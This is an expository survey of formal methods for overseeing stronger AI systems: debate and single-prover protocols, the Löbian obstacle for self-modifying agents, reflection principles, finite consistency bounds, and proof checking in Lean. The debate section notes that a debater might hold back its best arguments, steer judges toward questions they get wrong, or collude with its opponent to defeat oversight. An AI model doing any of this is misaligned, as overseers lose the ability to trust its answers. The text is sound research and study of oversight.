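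Sensitivity is measured by a number, ρ, which is about 4 for the claim of 66 papers. If Alice splits her claims d times in a row, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 runs would catch it more than 99% of the time. Splitting every claim into 99 parts five times in a row would produce about 9.5 billion final subclaims to check. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

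The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each side's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. The debaters must agree in advance on a simple rule for combining subclaims, and an honest Alice must be able to find a correct argument that is not too sensitive.

That last condition excludes many arguments. An ordinary mathematical proof split into its steps is as sensitive to error as an argument can be, because one false step invalidates it. This kind of debate suits claims supported by many pieces of evidence, while an overseer would do better to send a proof to a formal proof checker.

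### One prover without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. Their alternative, presented at ICML 2026, uses one prover. It also assumes that the argument is insensitive, meaning that its conclusion stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong.

The prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, so it can't change the list later. It then proves that the computation reaches the claimed conclusion from these answers. Finally, the checker picks entries at random and asks the human the same questions. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the answers are false, 500 random checks miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time.

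The human answers O(1/ε) questions, however long the computation is. But this version is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, because a more powerful one might break the cryptography. Another version is secure against provers of any power, but it takes more rounds and more work for the checker.

A separate protocol does not need the assumption about errors and queries the oracle only once, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can be.

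### Optimal play and trained systems

A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post argued that safety arguments based on such theorems don't apply to real systems, because no machine we build will play these games optimally. Optimal players would solve problems outside P (assuming P ≠ PSPACE), while physical machines, according to the commenter, can solve only problems in P.

Another commenter replied that complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with input size, while people and machines can do only a fixed amount of computation. A person can solve a tiny instance of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The same commenter trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably works under ideal conditions. Such a proof is a good reason to study a protocol but a weak reason to rely on it.

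Doubly-efficient debate answers the argument more directly, because its honest strategy runs in polynomial time. It is still unknown whether training will find that strategy. Irving and colleagues had already worried that two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any, and then start losing to lies again.

The objection matters much less for interactive proofs with a single prover. They are sound against every prover, so a badly trained one only fails to convince the checker of true claims. In a debate, the checker rejects a false claim only if the opponent exposes it, so a weak or colluding opponent makes the debate unsound.

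The debate protocols also place different demands on training. For prover-estimator debate, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions if both players are within ε/2n of their best possible scores, where n is the length of the question. With ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, that means more than 80% correct answers if neither player could improve their score by more than 0.000025 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and the only known way to construct it takes exponential time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says this is probably unavoidable. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can use the same simple sampling rule against every opponent, which should be easier to learn.

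Experiments with debate offer limited reassurance. Irving and colleagues trained agents to debate which digit an image showed, before a judge that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. According to Li and colleagues, tests with language models provide some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges. None of these experiments involved a debater that was far more capable than its overseer and determined to deceive it.

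A debater might also hold back its best arguments so that training never reinforces them, or steer the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires reliable human judgments, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and evidence that training explores enough strategies. It also requires training to continue while the system is in use, and even then its argument covers only low-stakes settings.

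## Trusting a stronger reasoner without seeing its proofs

With certificates, interactive proofs and debates, the checker examines some evidence for every claim. This isn't always practical, because an AI system might make thousands of decisions a minute, and an overseer deciding today whether to switch on a new system cannot read the proofs it will find next year. The alternative is to examine the system once and then accept that whatever it proves is true.

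### What trust requires

For a theory T and a statement φ, □φ denotes the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves φ". A *reflection principle* for T consists of the statements □φ → φ for every φ, or for every φ of some kind. For example, the reflection principle equivalent to Rabin's theorem covers only Π¹₃ sentences.

An overseer who accepts T's axioms can establish φ by checking a proof of it in T, without a reflection principle. If the overseer knows only that such a proof exists, that establishes □φ, and concluding φ requires the reflection principle □φ → φ.

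Whether the overseer can prove the reflection principle depends on the overseer's axioms, not on the prover's ability. ZFC proves the principle for PA, because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth. An overseer who accepts ZFC can therefore rely on unseen PA proofs from any prover. The overseer must still make sure that the proofs exist, for instance by building a small proof checker into the system and verifying that the system acts only on conclusions the checker has accepted.

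If the system proves only that programs never misbehave, the overseer needs only a weaker assumption, Con(T), because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 statements. PA proves the reflection principle for any finite set of its own axioms, which Artemov uses in his work on consistency. But an overseer who uses the same theory as the prover cannot prove this principle for the whole theory.

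### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Here T can be any theory with basic arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs, such as PA or ZFC. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Let U be T with the extra axiom "not φ". U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would give a proof of φ in T.
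2. U proves both □φ → φ and "not φ", so it proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ.
3. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary, so U can carry it out too. From "T does not prove φ", U therefore derives that U is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. This contradicts step 1, so T must prove φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to Con(T), and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's.

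Suppose "safe" means that a program never deletes its owner's files. An overseer who uses only T can prove "if T proves this program safe, it is safe" only for programs that T proves safe anyway, so the overseer can never use the statement to learn anything new.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, modelled AI systems that modify themselves as *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem causes a problem for the most straightforward formal version, and they called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

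In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for a simple design. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the *suggester*, can propose another action, along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple *verifier* checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

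Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, with a better suggester and an equally good fallback. The agent needs a proof in T that this is at least as good as doing nothing. The natural proof would go as follows:

1. From the successor's code, T proves that whatever the successor observes, it will either take its own fallback action or have a proof in T that its chosen action is at least as good.
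2. If the successor has such a proof, then its action really is at least as good.
3. So the successor does at least as well as its fallback, and replacing the agent is fine.

Step 2 is a reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only if T also proves that no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback. The agent therefore rejects the successor, even though the argument that persuaded its designers to build the agent applies equally to the successor.

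The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has the same problem. It rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might "prove" that the best possible policy is the right one and adopt it by luck.

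An agent that simply assumed its own reliability would be worse off, because its theory would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with a *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument because of the Löbian obstacle, so it presses the button.

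An overseer can avoid the obstacle by using one fixed checker for every new proposal, since this doesn't require a proof about the checker's future verdicts. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring every self-modification to come with a proof, which makes it possible to prove properties of systems that rewrite themselves. But the obstacle returns if a modification can replace the checker.

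### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ, which is a stronger axiom than the consistency statement added at each rung of the consistency ladder. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and can't approve any more successors by this method. Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals would let the first agent postpone choosing how many rewrites to allow, but the rewrites would still run out because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

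Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom saying that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. Each agent tries to prove that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. If its successor will act only on such proofs, the agent can conclude that nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after the handover, which makes κ steps when its own is included.

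This theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0, which makes it true when κ is 1, and so on. But because the theory is sound even when κ is 0, it can't prove that κ is at least 1, so the agents never find out how long their guarantee lasts. They can't conclude that they are safe forever, although an outsider who knows that the theory is sound for every κ can.

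Benja Fallenstein found a method that allows unlimited rewrites. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves a reflection principle for the next. The principle covers only statements that every number passes some computable test, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t, so an agent still can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will eventually get pressed. No theory in the sequence proves that they are all sound, because it would then also prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a discounted sum of future rewards.

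All these constructions address part of a wider problem called *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines it as the study of reliable ways to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. The Alignment Forum page *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but the way it searched gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. Similarly, in tiling agents, an agent may reason about all the actions a successor might take, but not about which one it will take. The argument that fails in the Löbian obstacle already follows this rule, so the rule alone doesn't solve the problem.

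The workshop notes *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* report that the known solutions deal with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". Some researchers have turned to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* prefers this approach because the solutions look less suspicious and the results seem strong enough. However, Fallenstein and Soares note that a probabilistic system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

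### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov claims that PA can prove its own consistency, which may seem to offer another way to avoid the problem. He writes that this removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

His method, the *selector proof*, applies to an infinite sequence of statements F₀, F₁, F₂, .... It consists of a computable function that outputs a PA proof of Fₙ for each n, and a single PA proof that the function always succeeds. Mathematicians often argue this way without naming the method. For example, to prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, we explain how to calculate the coefficients for any given pair and how to prove that the result equals the product.

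For consistency, Fₙ is the statement that n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1. Given a number that encodes a PA proof, Artemov's function does the following:

1. It finds a limit on how complex the formulas in the proof are.
2. It writes a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. PA can define truth for any fixed level of complexity but, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, not for all formulas at once.
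3. It proves, going down the proof line by line, that every line is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it concludes that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1.

PA can prove that this always works, so PA proves "for every n, PA proves Fₙ". Gödel's second theorem rules out a PA proof of "for every n, Fₙ", and Artemov accepts this. To get from the first statement to the second, PA would need a reflection principle that it doesn't have. He cites a lemma of Gadsby that if PA could prove that some finite set of its axioms was enough for all the proofs of the Fₙ, it could prove Con(PA), because it has the reflection principle for finite sets of its axioms. Artemov's function uses induction for more and more complex formulas, so no finite set is enough.

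One objection to Artemov's method is that a trivial function also passes the formal test, so somebody has to judge informally that his function reflects a real consistency argument. He answers that Gödel's theorem depends on a similar judgement. PA proves a contrived version of its own consistency, due to J. Barkley Rosser, which logicians reject because it doesn't express what they mean by consistency. Another objection is that his method makes every true Π1 statement provable in his sense. In reply, he cites Kurahashi and Sinclaire's result that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any stronger theory.

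These replies are reasonable, and the disagreement is mostly about whether the series of statements or the single sentence Con(PA) should be called consistency. The choice of name makes little difference to an overseer. If the prover supplies a PA proof, Artemov's function can certify that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1, but the checker can see that by reading the last line. More generally, PA proves "if d is a proof of φ, then φ" for any particular proof d, but this gives an overseer no more than checking d would.

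To approve a successor in advance, an overseer needs a single conclusion that covers every proof the successor might find. A selector proof doesn't provide one. The overseer could adopt a rule that lets it infer "for every n, Fₙ" from "for every n, PA proves Fₙ", but that rule makes Con(PA) provable, so the result is a stronger theory, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

### Can a system be accurate, trusted and as capable as a person?

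Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once:

- **Accurate:** every answer it gives is correct, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate, for good reasons or bad.
- **Human-level:** it has some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

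An earlier version of the paper was titled *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, with "safe" in place of "accurate". Accuracy is much narrower than safety in the ordinary sense, since a system could give only correct answers and still help someone build a weapon.

In the main proof, a system A judges whether programs halt on every input. A program G takes as input another program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is valid and shows A judging that P halts on every input, G runs P on the same input that G received and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G halts immediately.

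If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when P always halts. But A can never output that verdict. If it did, we could run G on its own code and the record of that verdict, and G's output would have to differ from itself. So A gives no answer about G, though people who trust A can prove in a few lines that G always halts.

These people reason no better than A, but they assume without proof an extra premise, "A is accurate". In the same way, T + Con(T) proves a statement that T doesn't. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that another AI system with the same premise could also solve the problem. That system would face a new version of G built from its own code, as would a person whose reasoning could be written out as a program.

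The definition of "human-level" is also very strict, since failing to solve one problem disqualifies a system that surpasses people at everything else. An overseer loses little when A declines to answer questions about G. The theorem shows only that an accurate system must sometimes abstain, which is less alarming than if it showed that a trusted system must make mistakes.

In a version with a time limit, trusting A can save a great deal of computation. For any limit of N steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't halt within N steps. People who trust A can prove this with a proof whose length doesn't depend on N, but A itself must run for almost N steps before it can answer.

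### Does every checker need another checker?

Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a supervisor will still be reliable after its next self-modification. Adding another supervisor doesn't help, because the same result applies to it, so every finite tower has an uncertified system at the top.

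The proof assumes that every supervisor can run any program and also rewrites itself in ways that may break the property. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor would be useless because it could examine the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and the system could misbehave on one it hasn't examined. This is true of testing, but a proof checker reads the program's code and a proof about it, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

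A supervisor doesn't have to rewrite itself either. A proof checker can stay the same for years while the systems it checks change daily. Gumbau Mezquita himself discusses an arrangement in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. He notes that this keeps the verifier fast but forbids safe actions whose proofs are too complex. So the tower can end at its first level with a fixed checker. People must then judge whether to trust the checker's axioms and code. A proof that the code is correct, like the one for con-leche, reduces how much they must trust but still relies on axioms.

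The regress is a problem if each supervisor is a capable AI whose verdicts the overseer accepts without proofs. Relying on the top supervisor then requires a reflection principle for the theory it uses, and a supervisor with the same theory can't provide one.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update to an AI agent. In their simplest example, an agent scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that raise the score. For any such gate and a current agent that scores 0, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

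The result also holds for gates that use randomness and have an error rate of at most one third, because a program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. It doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. Asking only for a search that finds some improvement whenever the proposals include one isn't enough, even if the search can read the proposer's code.

An overseer can give up completeness here, as it can in the argument against containing a superintelligence. Moser and colleagues note that a gate that requires a proof of each improvement is sound if its proof system is sound. But the gate misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that an update raises the score from 0 to 1 requires proving that the current agent scores 0, which may mean proving that it runs forever. The gate never has to prove its own soundness, because it stays outside the loop and no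 update can change it.

Computing power can restore completeness in a limited setting. If the gate counts only what an agent achieves within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many proposals, it can simulate them all and find any improvement in this limited score. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem, because the gate's simulations take longer than the candidate's time limit, so a candidate that tried to run the gate inside itself would score 0.

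But the limited score can mislead an overseer even when the gate works perfectly. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that we can illustrate with 100 tasks. The first agent solves all 100, but too slowly for any to count towards the gate's score. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. After 50 updates, the gate has correctly measured a rise in the score from 0 to 50, but the number of tasks the agent can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 100 to 50. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit was long enough for the slow solutions to finish.

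## Trusting a stronger reasoner up to a proof length

If an overseer relies on proofs in T that programs never misbehave, without seeing those proofs, it has to assume Con(T), the claim that no proof in T of any length ends in a contradiction. But no real system will ever write a proof of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, so a weaker assumption may be enough. The *finite consistency statement* Con(T, n) is the claim that no proof in T of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction.

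Suppose T has a short proof that a program never deletes its owner's files, but the program deletes them at step t. That proof and a record of the run together give a contradiction in T. So if T has no contradiction of that length, the program doesn't delete the files at step t. A record of t steps takes up to about t² symbols, because it contains t snapshots of the memory, each up to about t symbols long. If the proof is no longer than the record, Con(T, 2¹⁰⁰) therefore guarantees that the program won't delete the files in roughly its first 2⁵⁰ steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would take about 13 days to run them.

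If Con(T, n) is true, even a very weak theory can prove it by brute force. Joosten (2006) explains in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* that the proof lists every string of up to n symbols and verifies that none is a T-proof of 0 = 1. The number of strings grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of two symbols and n = 300, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

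### A theory's proofs about itself

By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove Con(T), but it can prove Con(T, n) for each n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. Con(T, n) has only about log n symbols, because we can write n in binary.

Friedman's *Goedel's Second* (2017) gives a version of the argument. Whenever T proves something in m symbols, T can also prove that this proof exists, using a somewhat longer proof that checks the first. Let h(m) be an upper bound on the length of the longer proof, and choose m so that h(m) is about n.

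1. By Gödel's method, construct a sentence A that is equivalent to "T has no proof of A with m symbols or fewer".
2. If T had such a proof, it could also prove in about n symbols that the proof exists, which contradicts A. T would then have a contradiction of about n symbols.
3. So if Con(T, n) is true, A has no proof that short, which makes A true. This reasoning is elementary, so T has a very short proof of "if Con(T, n), then A".
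4. If T could prove Con(T, n) in slightly fewer than m symbols, adding the short proof from step 3 would give a proof of A within m symbols. Step 3 rules this out.

A proof of Con(T, n) therefore needs about m symbols or more. In 1979 Friedman used h(m) = m² and applied it twice, which gave a lower bound of n^(1/4). He now expects h(m) to be close to m. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) gives the best lower bound as about n/(log n)², for proofs in which one may name an object after proving that it exists.

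Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general statement. The length of that proof would grow only like log n, which is less than Friedman's lower bound of n^ε for large n.

Friedman also asked whether polynomial length is enough. Pudlák proved in the 1980s that it is for PA, ZF, and any theory that has finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences. Like Artemov's selector function, his proof uses *partial truth definitions*, which define truth only for formulas up to a certain complexity. Every formula in a proof of at most n symbols also has at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for such formulas using a formula of polynomial length. Artemov's function goes through one given proof at a time. Pudlák's argument instead covers all of the exponentially many proofs of at most n symbols, showing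 that every line in them is true and so none of them ends in 0 = 1.

In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Chow (2018) doubts that the upper bound matters much philosophically, because anyone who finds proofs in T convincing presumably accepts Con(T) already. A cautious overseer would want the proof in a theory S that is easier to trust than T.

### A weaker theory's proofs about a stronger one

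If S is strong enough to prove Con(T), it can prove Con(T, n) in about log n symbols. For example, a checker that accepts ZFC can verify Con(PA, 2¹⁰⁰⁰) from a short proof. The hard case is when the overseer accepts only PA but the prover uses ZFC.

Friedman's lower bound limits such an overseer. If S is part of T, every S-proof is also a T-proof, so any S-proof of Con(T, n) also has at least n^ε symbols. With the bound of n/(log n)², a proof of Con(T, 2¹⁰⁰) would have on the order of 10²⁶ symbols, ignoring a constant factor, which is too many for any checker to read.

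Pudlák conjectures that if T proves Con(S), then the shortest S-proofs of Con(T, n) are much longer than this minimum, and no polynomial in n bounds their length. The conjecture applies to consistent theories that include the bounded arithmetic S¹₂ and have axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time. The simplest case is T = S + Con(S).

Joosten finds it hard to see how S could prove the finite consistency of a much stronger theory except by listing all the candidate proofs. Pudlák adds that polynomial-length proofs can be chained. If R has such proofs of the finite consistency of S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. So if every theory had them for the next rung of the ladder, every theory would have them for all the finite rungs, which seems too good to be true.

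A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose that NP = coNP.

1. A contradiction with at most n symbols is a certificate that Con(T, n) is false, and a program can check it in time polynomial in n. If NP = coNP, every true Con(T, n) also has a certificate of polynomial length.
2. Let S be a weak theory of arithmetic with every true statement of the form Con(T, n) as an extra axiom, written with its certificate attached. A program can recognise these axioms quickly by checking the certificates.
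3. S then has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent T. One such T is S + Con(S), which proves Con(S), so the conjecture is false.

The conjecture therefore implies NP ≠ coNP. This in turn implies P ≠ NP, because NP and coNP would be the same if P = NP.

### Optimal proof systems

A weaker conjecture is that for every S there is some consistent T, perhaps far stronger than S, for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n). *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) distinguishes this from the conjecture about S + Con(S), which implies the weaker one.

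In *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories and the Complexity of Computations* (1989), Krajíček and Pudlák proved that the weaker conjecture is true exactly when there is no *optimal* proof system. A proof system for tautologies, in Cook and Reckhow's sense, is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. They proved the equivalence by converting proof systems into theories and back.

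- **From a system to a theory.** Let P be an optimal system, and let S be a weak theory plus the axiom "everything P proves is a tautology". For any consistent T, we can write Con(T, n) as a tautology of polynomial length, with variables for the bits of a possible proof. Some proof system has all these tautologies as axioms, so P has polynomial-length proofs of them. S can check those proofs and use its extra axiom to conclude Con(T, n).
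- **From a theory to a system.** Suppose S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent T. Define a system in which a proof of a formula is an S-proof that the formula is a tautology. To compare it with a rival system Q, let T be a weak theory plus the axiom that Q is sound. If Q proved a formula that was not a tautology, T would have a short contradiction. S can rule out that contradiction in polynomial length, and so it can prove that the formula is a tautology.

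With an optimal system, an overseer could use one fixed checker with weak arithmetic and a single extra axiom to verify polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent theory T a prover might use. Krajíček and Pudlák observe that, if the polynomial were small, this would achieve a finite version of Hilbert's programme, and they conjecture that it is impossible. If NP = coNP, an optimal system exists, but nobody knows whether the converse is true.

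### Axioms that are cheap to add

S does have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of some stronger theories. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for adding an axiom φ. If S has polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency, and S¹₂ proves that S + φ is consistent if S is, then S also has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S + φ, n). A similar argument works for adding the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis to ZF, because Gödel's constructible universe gives a mechanical way to turn any contradiction in the larger theory into one in ZF that is only polynomially longer. But these two axioms don't help prove any more programs safe.

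Let S be a consistent theory with finitely many axioms that can encode sequences, and let U be any consistent extension of S. Pavel Hrubeš constructs a true Π1 sentence φ that even U cannot prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S + φ, n). In Pudlák's presentation, φ refers to itself and is equivalent to "for every U-proof of φ, of length k, there is an S-proof of 'not φ' of length at most 2ᵏ".

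Suppose S + φ had a contradiction of about n symbols. Then S would have a proof of "not φ" of about that length. There are fewer than n strings shorter than log₂ n, so S can check them all and confirm that none is a U-proof of φ. Every U-proof of φ therefore has a length k with 2ᵏ ≥ n, so the supposed proof of "not φ" is short enough to make φ true. S could turn this argument into a proof of φ and would then have a contradiction of polynomial length. But S has polynomial-length proofs that it has no contradiction that short.

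Freund and Pakhomov (2017) found a more natural example in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. *Slow consistency* is the statement that, for every x at which the fast-growing function F at ε₀ has a value, PA is consistent when its induction axioms are restricted to formulas with at most x alternating blocks of "every" and "some". The function has a value for every x, but PA cannot prove this, just as it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA cannot prove slow consistency either, and even with slow consistency added as an axiom, it cannot prove Con(PA).

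Freund and Pakhomov prove that, for each n, PA has a proof of length polynomial in n that the theory "PA plus slow consistency" has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. A weak part of PA proves that if F(n) has a value, then no such contradiction proof exists. For each particular n, PA can prove in polynomial length that F(n) has a value.

Neither example refutes Pudlák's conjecture, which applies only when the stronger theory proves Con(S). Freund and Pakhomov show that the first step of their argument fails if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency. Still, an overseer who wants a prover to use more axioms could start with ones like these, for which the proofs of consistency up to a given length are short. In each example, the extra axiom lets the prover show that at least one more program is safe.

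### While the conjecture is open

Chow gives the example of the mathematician Edward Nelson, who accepted only theories weaker than primitive recursive arithmetic. Chow argues that if the conjecture is true, nobody could show Nelson a proof of Con(PA, 2¹⁰⁰) that he would believe, because any such proof would be infeasibly long.

For an overseer with a weak checker, the conjecture means that a proof of Con(T, n) can be far longer than the T-proofs it covers. Suppose that proof has n² symbols, which is fewer than the conjecture predicts for infinitely many n. To trust T-proofs of up to a billion symbols without reading them, the checker would first have to read 10¹⁸ symbols. If the overseer accepts T's axioms, the checker could instead use the same effort to read a billion of those T-proofs in full. Otherwise, the overseer may have to ask for proofs in S.

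The conjecture is about how proof length grows with n, so it does not determine the length for any particular n. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) points out that one can add Con(T, 1000) to S as an axiom, which makes that case and all smaller ones easy to prove. Chow's conclusion about 2¹⁰⁰ therefore needs an explicit lower bound, such as n/(log n)², not just the conjecture.

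*Polynomial Consistency Proofs* (Freund 2018) described the main question as "wide open", and it still is. Monroe had proposed that S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S + φ, n) exactly when elementary arithmetic proves that S + φ is consistent if S is. He later refuted this using Hrubeš's construction. He also proves a result about the theories T_k, where T_k is weak arithmetic with exponentiation plus the true value of the busy beaver number BB(k). There is no optimal proof system if and only if every sound theory S of the kind considered here has, for all large enough k, no polynomial-length proofs of T_k's finite consistency. These theories are natural test cases because, for any given theory, the value of BB(k) for large enough k settles whether a search for a contradiction in that theory ever halts.

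Monroe's new conjecture, *Kolmogorov Blindness*, concerns random strings, meaning strings that no much shorter program can output. Nearly all long strings are random in this sense. The conjecture predicts that for any sound theory S that has finitely many axioms and can encode sequences, adding the axiom that a particular long string is random produces a theory whose finite consistency S can prove only with exponentially long proofs. This would imply NP ≠ coNP, so the conjecture is probably very hard to prove too. Monroe's *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes whether short proofs exist from whether a theory can prove that they exist. An overseer who has a short proof of Con(T, n) for the required n doesn't need a general theorem that such proofs exist.

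The overseer can accept a valid S-proof of Con(T, n) from any prover, whether or not the conjecture is true. Not receiving one is no evidence that T is inconsistent, since the shortest proof may be too long to write. The overseer also should not rule out short proofs because experts expect none. Pudlák found polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) in T itself, although, as Krajíček and Pudlák note, one might suspect that such proofs must be exponentially long.

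An overseer without such a proof can still adopt Con(T, n) as an axiom for one large n. This is a weaker assumption than Con(T), because it would hold even if T were inconsistent, as long as the shortest proof of a contradiction in T had more than n symbols.

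## What small proof checkers have caught and missed

The theorems about certificates assume that the checker applies its rules perfectly and that the formal claim means what the overseer thinks it means. Either assumption can fail in practice. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems write proofs that hardly anyone could check by hand and a small program accepts or rejects them.

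### Lean's kernel

That program is usually the kernel of Lean. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. In his talk *Lean* (2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof that 3 is odd consists of a value of k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts the proof if k is 1 but rejects it if k is 2, because 2k + 1 is then 5.

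People and AI systems rarely write out every step. They call *tactics*, which are programs that search for the missing steps, and the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. Tactics can therefore be complicated and unreliable without making Lean unsound.

Lean's kernel is small, with thousands of lines of code compared with 13 million in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its axioms are strong. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after we add, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets built below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean can therefore prove Con(ZFC), but not the consistency of its own theory (if that theory is consistent). Lean's record is evidence about small checkers with strong axioms, but only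 weak evidence of how far an overseer could get with PA alone.

Lean has caught mistakes by experts. The mathematician Terence Tao found an error in one of his papers when Lean rejected a step. He had assumed n > 2, but the step needed n > 3. De Moura also describes Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, which exposed an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of a network protocol.

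### The AI-written proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that the manuscripts offered full or partial solutions to 372 of the problems, and that the model took about three hours per result on average.

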